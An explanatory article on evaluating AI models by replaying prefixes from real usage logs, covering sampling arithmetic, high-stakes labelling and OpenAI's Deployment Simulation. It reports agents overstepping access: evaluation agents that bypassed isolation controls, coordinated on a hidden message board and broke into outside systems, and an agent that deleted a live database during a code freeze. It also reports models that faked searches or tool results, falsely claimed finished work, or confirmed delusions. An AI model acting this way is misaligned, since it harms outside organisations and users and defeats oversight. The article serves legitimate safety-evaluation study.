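# Testing AI models on rare, high-stakes situations when test cases come from real usage

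## What does it mean to test an AI model on real usage?

Testing an AI model on real usage means giving a new model the situations that people have already put to an older one, and recording what the new model does. These situations come from a product's logs, which can be conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or records of an AI agent. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself and can run commands, edit files and send messages. Developers run these tests shortly before a release, when they have to decide whether the model is safe enough for the public.

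Most of these are propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do in a situation rather than what it is able to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A capability test of a coding agent might check whether the model can write the command that wipes a database, which any competent coding model can do. A company about to give the agent access to its own database wants to know whether the agent will wipe it when someone asks it to free up some disk space.

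The two kinds of test also differ in what counts as a result. One clear success is usually enough to show that a model has a capability. A propensity is a frequency, which only has meaning relative to some set of occasions, so the result depends on where the test cases come from. A model can look careful on one set of cases and reckless on another, even if both measurements are correct. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that much current practice reduces behaviour to a single score that shifts with the mixture of situations in the benchmark. They add that many tests elicit a tendency outside any real or consequential setting, for example by asking the model what it would do.

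### Where test cases come from

The oldest way to get test cases is to write them. Romero and colleagues had a language model write 8,376 multiple-choice items, set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item offers one option that fits the stated objective, one that expresses the bias under study, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. Other written tests are closer to actual work, such as one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in its 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The test places the model partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, with little time and no human to ask. A second model invents the output of every command. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of these runs. That figure measures behaviour under pressure that Anthropic devised,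 so it doesn't show how often users' agents come under such pressure.

A second source is real prompts that once caused trouble. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built one such set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and error rates on it do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the selected prompts in the hate category, about a thousand times its production rate of 11.4 per 100,000 answers for that category. A selected set is good for checking whether a new model still makes the old one's mistakes, but without further correction it is close to useless for estimating how often users will meet them.

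The remaining option is a uniform sample, in which every logged case has the same chance of selection. Because difficulty doesn't affect selection, the failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate in actual use. The sample approximates the usage distribution, which is the mix of situations that come up in deployment and how often each occurs.

A test built to resemble real usage includes mundane conversations too. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a random sample of roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their release. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Other researchers had instead selected small sets of hard prompts from the same collection.

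### Prefix and replay

A logged conversation already contains the old model's answer, so testers cut the conversation off before that answer and use what remains as the test question.

Suppose a user asked a coding agent last month to tidy up a customer database. The agent, running on an older model, listed the tables, merged some duplicate entries, and found a table called "orders_old" that nobody had opened for a year. It had permission to delete the table, but it stopped and asked the user. To test a new model, the tester cuts the log just before that question. A logged conversation or agent run that ends where the model must act next is called a prefix. In a replay, the tester gives the prefix to the new model and records its next move. If the new model deletes the table without asking, the tester has found a failure without losing any customer's records, provided the replay ran against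 a copy or simulation of the database.

Anthropic staff searched internal transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed running jobs or forced changes through version control without explicit permission. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step, had both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produce one next action, and used another language model to judge whether that action was destructive. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the transcripts. Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the replays, even though every original session had gone wrong at that point. A model given the same shortened transcript several times may do different things, so testers report how often it misbehaves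 in a situation.

Replay and uniform sampling are separate choices. Anthropic's test replayed real prefixes that were chosen because something had gone wrong in them, so its rates don't measure how often Claude Code destroys things in a normal week. Williams and colleagues used both methods in the study that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. They drew user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic and replayed the prefixes with the model due for release.

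Replay shows how a new model behaves in situations that the old model got into, because the old model made the earlier moves in the prefix. In the database example, a new model that works differently might never have reached "orders_old", or might have reached it with a backup already made.

### Why developers turned to real usage

Written tests are narrow because somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A safety team would probably not have thought to test for that in advance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught the habit before release. This finding was made in hindsight and concerns one fairly common behaviour,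 so it is encouraging rather than conclusive. Written tests also take people and time to extend to a new risk, whereas replaying more traffic takes mostly computing power.

Tests that people write or select are also unrepresentative, as the figures for hateful content show. To learn whether a problem will become more common after launch, a developer needs test cases in the same proportions as they occur in real usage.

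A model may behave better in a test if it can tell the test from real work. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, faces the same constraint. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), such evaluations depend on simulations realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates how it would behave in similar deployment situations.

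Replay has since become part of release decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor. In comparing the two methods, however, OpenAI still considers traditional, targeted tests the better choice for rare, severe risks.

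### Where the expected harm lies

The reason for that concession is easiest to see if one splits the expected harm of a deployment into its parts. Divide everything the model meets into kinds of situation that do not overlap. Then:

expected harm = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of exposure rate × conditional misbehaviour rate × harm per failure

The exposure rate is how often a given kind of situation occurs in real usage. The conditional misbehaviour rate is how often the model misbehaves in that kind of situation. Harm per failure is the average damage caused each time the model misbehaves there.

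The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe 100,000 conversations with some assistant, and one unit of harm is a mild nuisance.

| Kind of situation | Times met | Conditional misbehaviour rate | Expected failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 90,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Routine agent task | 9,999 | 1 in 100 | about 100 | 5 | about 500 |
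| Agent with full rights over a live database that has no backup | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

The database situation occurs once in 100,000 conversations and accounts for 77% of the expected harm. It counts as high-stakes whether or not the model misbehaves, because misbehaviour in it could cause severe or irreversible harm. If a tester replays a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations, once each, there is about a 98% chance that the sample will contain no database failure. The tester will then see about 190 failures, nearly all of them small, and estimate the expected harm at around 590 units, when the true figure is 2,590.

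Comparisons between models, which release decisions usually depend on, can go wrong in the same way. For example, a new version might halve the misbehaviour rate in the first two rows but double it in the last, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. A tester would then expect to see 95 failures instead of 190, even though expected harm would rise from 2,590 to 4,295.

This argument depends on the very large harm figure in the last row. If losing the database caused 1,000 units of harm instead of 100,000, that row would contribute 20 units and a uniform sample would give an adequate picture. The argument applies only to products where a single failure can be enormously worse than a typical one, which is more plausible for agents with wide permissions than for a chatbot that answers homework questions.

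The decomposition also clarifies what each source of test cases can supply. Logs give exposure rates for situations common enough to appear in them. A uniform replay gives the product of the exposure rate and the conditional misbehaviour rate. A realistic written scenario gives a conditional misbehaviour rate, but not the situation's exposure rate. None of these sources gives the harm per failure, which somebody has to judge.

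### What "rare" can refer to

People who discuss rare failures often mean different things. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a million replays would probably miss. A failure rate that low can arise in several ways.

A situation may be rare even though the model often fails in it. For example, an agent might come across the only copy of a company's records once in five million conversations, and delete it half the time. Anyone who had the right prefix would see the failure after a few replays, so the only difficulty is finding or making that prefix.

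The situation may also be common and the response rare. For example, users might ask for help with code in one conversation in ten, and the model might insert something malicious in one in a million of those. More varied test cases would not help much, because the logs already contain plenty of suitable prefixes. A tester might still have to replay them a million times to see the failure once.

The situation and the misbehavior can also both be rare. For example, a situation might occur once in 10,000 conversations, and the model might misbehave in one out of 1,000 such cases. The tester then has to collect unusual prefixes and replay each one many times.

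A uniform sample cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the product, which is one in ten million in all of them. In practice, too, a clean result rarely shows which kind of failure the test would have missed. External testers who examined versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic found no unprompted case of the model compromising AI safety research. The system card lists ways the tests could have missed such a tendency. The model might act on it extremely rarely, which would be a rare response. Or it might act only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or when some other trigger was present, which would be a rare situation.

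Researchers have proposed several ways to test rare cases. Testers can sample these cases more often than they occur and correct the results for this, make failures artificially frequent and then estimate their true probability, or extrapolate from milder cases to severe ones. If the logs contain no suitable cases, testers can write scenarios themselves.

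## Which situations are high-stakes, and why do usage logs lack them?

An agent with full rights over a live database that has no backup is clearly in a high-stakes situation. Most logs are harder to judge, and two readers may disagree about whether a mistake by the model could cause severe harm. They are more likely to agree if they look for specific features, mainly irreversibility, privilege and conflict of interest.

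*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe AI agent partly as one that stays within its permissions, avoids irreversible actions, and asks for confirmation before it writes to protected resources, sends messages to outsiders or makes payments. This definition applies to what an agent does, but someone choosing test cases needs to label the situation before the new model acts in it. The label therefore has to depend on the prefix and on the actions open to the model where the prefix ends.

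### Irreversibility

The labeller lists the actions that would be natural next steps in the task, and asks who could undo the effect of each one and how hard that would be. The list leaves out other possible actions because an agent that can run any command could wipe the machine at any step. If those actions counted, the label would apply to every step and couldn't be used to sort them.

An effect is reversible if the user or the operator (the business that runs the product) could restore the earlier state within an hour, using means that the log shows are available. It is hard to reverse if this would take longer or need outside help, and irreversible if nobody could do it. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but everyone who labels logs needs to use the same limit.

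When an agent is about to delete a file to free up disk space, the log may show a nightly backup on another machine. The deletion is then reversible, except for any changes the user has made since that backup. If the only backup is in the folder the agent is clearing, the deletion is irreversible. Often the log doesn't mention a backup, and the label should then be "unknown", because guessing "reversible" would drop dangerous cases from the high-stakes group and guessing "irreversible" would add many harmless ones.

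Whether an action is irreversible depends on its effect, which may last even if no data is lost. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the original list is intact, but the disclosure can't be undone. In a chatbot conversation, the user usually takes the irreversible step, such as sending a message that the model wrote, so the labeller has to consider what the user is about to do with the answer.

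Some irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a meeting reminder. The labeller therefore also has to judge how much damage the action could do, and two people will sometimes disagree about that.

### Privilege

A situation is privileged if the model's access lets it use someone's credentials, spend money, change a system that other people depend on, or read or alter other people's data. Here the labeller considers everything the access allows, whatever the task. An agent with the password to a company's live database is in a privileged situation even if its task is to change the colour of a button.

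The situation is not privileged if the same agent works on a test copy that contains only invented customers, but it is if the copy contains real customer records, because the agent could leak them. Read-only access to patients' records makes a situation privileged for the same reason. So does a password in a file that the agent can open, even if nobody gave the agent the password.

An agent that is told not to use some of its access still has that access. Qi and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a live production database, including records for over a thousand users, during a code freeze, even though its instructions required human approval for any change. A labeller who treated the freeze as a limit on the agent's access would have wrongly called this situation unprivileged. Whether it was also irreversible depends on the backups.

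### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists if the labeller can complete this sentence from the log: "By doing this, the model would serve A at the expense of B." A can be an instruction, a score the model is trying to raise, or the model's own continued operation. B is the user, the operator or a third party.

A shop might tell its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand of phone. This creates no conflict when a customer asks about opening hours, but it does when a customer asks which phone would suit a parent with poor eyesight, because following the instruction may be worse for the customer.

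Conflicts that come from training are harder to label, because the log doesn't show how the developer trained the model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Training on such ratings could push a model towards agreeing with people when it shouldn't. Some of that pressure exists whenever a user hopes for a particular answer, so a label that counted all of those conversations would be nearly useless. A narrower rule would count only cases where the user asks the model to confirm a belief or approve a decision and acting on a false answer could do damage. For example, it would count a user asking the model to confirm that their neighbours are spying on them.

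Each failure does more harm when the model's actions are irreversible or it has privileged access. A conflict of interest mainly makes the model more likely to misbehave in that situation, because misbehaviour then serves some purpose. The shop's assistant has a conflict but can do little damage, so its situation isn't high-stakes, whereas the same conflict would be high-stakes in an agent that manages a pension fund.

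### How often do these situations occur?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email) from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude labelled each call from the instructions and conversation history around it. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

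The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when they didn't. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

The 0.8% could be too low or too high as an estimate of exposure. It counts only actions that agents took, so it would miss an agent that considered deleting an old table but asked the user instead, even though a tester would very much want that prefix. It could be too high because Anthropic could not tell real work from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations.

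How common irreversible actions appear also depends on whether we count calls or runs. If an agent makes 100 calls in a run, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs will contain at least one irreversible action. The true share of runs is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain products. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't measure the true share from its sample.

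Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic set no rigid criteria for the scores and treats them as comparisons between actions. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit averaged only 2.2. An agent that trades with someone's money is clearly in a privileged situation, and a bad trade is hard to undo. The low score may be fair if the trades were simulated, which Anthropic could not determine, but a single risk score can obscure these details. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the most unusual uses don't appear.

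Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer chats with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out chats of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, meaning someone in an acute crisis or with an imminent safety concern. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential for reality distortion was severe, meaning that the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

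Only the rate for vulnerable users is an exposure rate, because it describes the user's circumstances regardless of how the model replied. The 0.076% also depends on the model's reply, so it is already the product of an exposure rate and a conditional misbehaviour rate. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as users who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They think those rates are probably lower bounds, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

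| What the label describes | Rate | Share of what | Relation to exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action appears irreversible | 0.8% | API tool calls | Omits cases where the agent held back | Anthropic |
| User is severely vulnerable | about 1 in 300 | Consumer chats | Exposure rate | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 | Consumer chats | Exposure and misbehaviour combined | Sharma and colleagues |
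| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 | Consumer chats | Exposure, misbehaviour and visible harm combined | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 | Consumer chats | Exposure, misbehaviour and visible harm combined | Sharma and colleagues |

Labelling errors affect rare labels most. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but by that measure "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. If a model correctly rated 1,000 severe conversations but also rated 5% of 10,000 moderate ones as severe, it would report 1,500 severe cases, and all its ratings would still count as agreement. The screening step causes an error in the other direction, because it lost about a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating.

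The study also found that the potential for distortion was more common with more vulnerable users, who are less able to cope with a bad answer. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's average misbehaviour rate holds in high-stakes conversations.

None of these situations is very rare. If ChatGPT's users resembled Claude's, a uniform sample of 1.3 million conversations would contain more than 4,000 with severely vulnerable users. But the situations that worry safety teams most combine several features, such as an irreversible action on a live system with no human watching. Anthropic found only a few groups of tool calls with both high risk and high autonomy. Multiplying the separate rates would not give the frequency of such combinations, because the features aren't independent.

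### Missed by chance

A situation can appear in the logs but not in a sample of them. In a uniform sample, the expected number of times it appears is the sample size multiplied by its exposure rate. If a situation makes up one in a million eligible conversations, a sample of 200,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no examples of it, while a sample of ten million will contain about ten. A larger sample solves this problem, but it may have to be very large if failures in that situation are also rare.

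### Left out of the data

A situation may also occur in parts of a product's traffic that testers cannot or do not use. In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history
- traffic from OpenAI's own employees
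- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
- the API
- Codex
- conversations with file attachments, which their processing pipeline could not yet handle

About 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 remained. Roughly 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and the rest came in equal parts from three earlier models.

Many of these exclusions protect users' privacy, but they remove high-stakes situations much more often than ordinary ones. Other companies use the API to connect models to their own databases and payment systems. Codex edits files and runs commands. Enterprise users work with their employers' confidential information, and attachments include contracts, medical letters and spreadsheets of other people's details. People may also choose a Temporary Chat, or refuse to share their data, because the subject is sensitive. The remaining traffic is mostly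 consumer chat, where the model has access to less that it could damage. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 60% of a developer's traffic is eligible for sampling, and that one in a million eligible conversations involves access to a live system, compared with one in 1,000 in the other 40%. The rate across all traffic is then about one in 2,500. A large sample of the eligible traffic would put the rate near one in a million, about 400 times too low. Sampling more of that traffic would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

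The only remedy is to get data from the missing traffic. Williams and colleagues did some of this in a separate experiment, using roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees. They sampled uniformly from the runs for which they had a complete copy of the code as it stood at the time. These runs include the kind of access that consumer chats lack. Still, OpenAI's engineers are not typical coding-agent users, and runs that mainly change something outside the code, such as a cloud account, may be less likely to have a complete copy.

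### Not in anyone's logs yet

Some situations are missing from usage logs because no model has been in them yet. Suppose an accounting product starts letting its assistant pay invoices on 1 March. The logs from before that date contain no decisions by the assistant about whether to pay an invoice, so replaying all of them would not test how it makes those decisions. The logs will include such decisions only after the launch, when the assistant is already spending real money.

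People also use existing tools differently as they come to trust them. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. These stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

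Agents were also barely used in some of the fields where mistakes are most serious. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A test set drawn from early 2026 usage would therefore contain many decisions about code and few about, say, medical treatment. Anthropic expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries.

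Williams and colleagues found some evidence that changes in usage matter less than one might fear. They replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and again on prefixes from its own. If the replay had otherwise been perfect, using the older prefixes would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category of misbehaviour. Inaccuracies in the replay itself caused the largest errors. These results support using recent logs to forecast fairly common problems in chat, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of access. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating them as evidence that the method would withstand a sudden change in what models can do. They add that if a new tool creates a rare risk that old prefixes don't bring out, even deliberately sampling more of the risky prefixes would not be enough.

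A tester who notices that a situation is missing can usually find out which explanation applies. If the tester searches all the eligible logs and finds the situation, the sample missed it by chance. If it isn't there, the tester can check whether the data included the relevant product and whether anyone was using it that way yet.

### The 2026 incidents

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in evaluation runs, which a sample of user chats does not contain. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates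 AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each of which was supposed to be working in its own isolated environment.

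These runs had all the features that raise the stakes. The agents held credentials for other people's systems. They copied private data, which nobody can undo. Cheating on their assigned task served the agents' aim of passing the test but harmed Hugging Face. But OpenAI used the main model only internally and ran it with fewer safeguards than a public product, so even a complete set of that month's ChatGPT conversations would not have included these runs.

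OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet. Anyone who labelled the models' privilege from the instructions alone would have got it wrong, so labellers need to know what access a model really had.

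The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while a newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The rate of one in 23,500 also doesn't apply to customers' use, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products and says would have blocked the behaviour.

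Such runs belong in an estimate of the harm a model may do, even though no customer was using the model, because the organisations whose systems the models entered were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. A developer's own evaluations are among the situations its models encounter, and they may involve more dangerous access than nearly anything in a chat log. Leaving these runs out of usage logs is reasonable if the aim is to predict what customers will see.

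In these cases the developers already had the records they needed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant. Adding internal evaluation runs to the pool of test cases would have brought in such situations, which no number of extra user conversations could have done.

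## How rare can a failure be before a sample of real conversations misses it?

A replay can miss a rare failure even when the logs contain the right kind of situation. How rare a failure has to be before a replay is likely to miss it depends mainly on the number of cases replayed, and basic probability is enough to calculate it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of all cases, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random. Each case passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so:

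chance of seeing no failure in n cases = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a sample of n conversations will contain np failures on average. When that average is one, there is still a 37% chance that the sample contains none. The chance falls to 14% when the average is two and 5% when it is three.

If a tester finds no failures in a sample of n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate, at least 95% of such samples would have included a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

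Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for their 100,000 WildChat conversations. If the true rate is about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, they have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. They also say they can estimate rates as low as 0.001%, but that corresponds to a single flagged answer, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

| Replays, none with a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that this many replays reveal a 1-in-10-million failure |
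|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1% |
| 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 7% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

These best-case bounds assume that the grader catches every failure and that the cases are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. A thousand prefixes from one company's automated script count for little more than a single case.

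### A worked example

Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 conversations, such as an agent having full rights over a live database with no backup. If the model misbehaves in 1% of these situations, the failure occurs on average once in 10 million conversations.

A million replays will contain about 10 such situations and, on average, 0.1 failures, so the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million for the overall failure rate, which is 30 times the true rate. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, the true rate means 10 lost databases a day, but the test cannot rule out 300.

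The tester learns even less about how the model behaves in the situation itself. After 10 cases with no failure, the tester can't rule out any conditional misbehaviour rate r for which (1 − r)^10 is at least 5%, which means any rate up to 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is only approximate for small samples.) The result is consistent with a model that wipes one database in a hundred and also with one that wipes one in four.

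To get the bound down to 1%, the tester needs about 300 of these situations, which requires a uniform sample of 30 million conversations. Without a larger sample, the tester can replay each of the 10 prefixes 100 times, which would almost certainly expose a model that fails 1% of the time in every one of them. But if the model fails every time in one such situation out of a hundred and never in the others, 10 prefixes would miss the problem 90% of the time, however often the tester replayed them.

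### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation shows how far a developer can get with samples of this size. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw prefixes uniformly from recent traffic.
2. Replay them with the new model in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
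4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the share of answers it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The new model writes only one answer per prefix because simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve results in early experiments. The team tried the method on its 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

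The forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included cases where the model invented a tool's results, claimed to have finished a task it hadn't, or said it thought it was being tested. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team replayed conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. They then compared the forecasts with two weeks of real GPT-5.4 conversations in March 2026.

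The rarest of the 20 categories in that real traffic was evaluation awareness, at 2.2 per 100,000 answers, or 1 in 45,000. The most common, at 1 in 310, was stating something as fact when the model's reasoning indicated it was untrue. So these forecasts covered fairly common failures, and no category included destroyed data or misused access.

### What the forecasts got right

Before a release, developers most want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation and OpenAI's selected sets of hard prompts predicted this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts in 7. The simulation was wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where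 it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers.

The simulation's lead over the hard prompts is a little smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had passed every prompt, so the results didn't indicate a direction. In the other ten cases, the hard prompts were right seven times and the simulation nine times. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release that the team forecast without knowing the outcome. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

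The extremism cases are still informative because the real rate of extremist content changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 at each release, while the hard prompts produced no failures throughout. A small test set with no failures cannot show whether a rare failure has become more or less common, even if its prompts were chosen for difficulty.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts of exact rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

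However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the real rates. With the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 if we assume that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with reusing the previous model's rates, and the simulation did not beat it. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the count they later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, and only a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence for the simulation.

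The simulation predicted better than the old rates mainly when the rates changed a lot. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation had the smaller error for eight of them. It had the smaller error for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer cannot know before release which categories will change a lot, but large changes are the ones that call for a warning, so the method has some value despite the overall result.

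The average also depends very little on rare failures, so even a clear win on this test would have been weak evidence about rare events. Extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted a rise. But its poor forecast for fabricated facts, a much more common failure, counted about 70 times as much against it as the extremism forecast counted in its favour.

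The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the browser-as-calculator behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the gap, because 200,000 replays would have contained about 70 examples at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to only three or four.

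### Errors that more replays cannot fix

Like most of the study's largest errors, this one seems to have come mainly from an unrealistic replay rather than from the older prefixes. Williams and colleagues inferred this because the error remained when they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, where only the replay environment differed from real use. They suspect that their replays ran through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Errors from the replay and from older prefixes can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic.

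Replaying more conversations doesn't reduce this kind of error, so the rule of three can set the upper limit on the failure rate too low. If replay makes a failure look 21 times rarer than it is, the real rate could still be 63 in a million after a million replays with no failures, though the rule would put the limit at 3 in a million.

The choice of prefixes matters too. Replays of WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic, which is two to three years newer. In the six categories that seemed to Sheahan and Carroll most connected to work with tools and agents, the WildChat errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is a bad sign for testing agents with wide permissions, since old chats contain almost nothing like their work.

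Even in recent traffic, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within the life of a single model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues think that using only the newest prefixes might reduce the error, but they can't be sure because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

### Changes to the preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests, meaning they filed them in a public registry before looking at the outcomes. This prevents researchers from choosing the test that suits the results. But the team later revised both the forecasts and the figures it compared them with.

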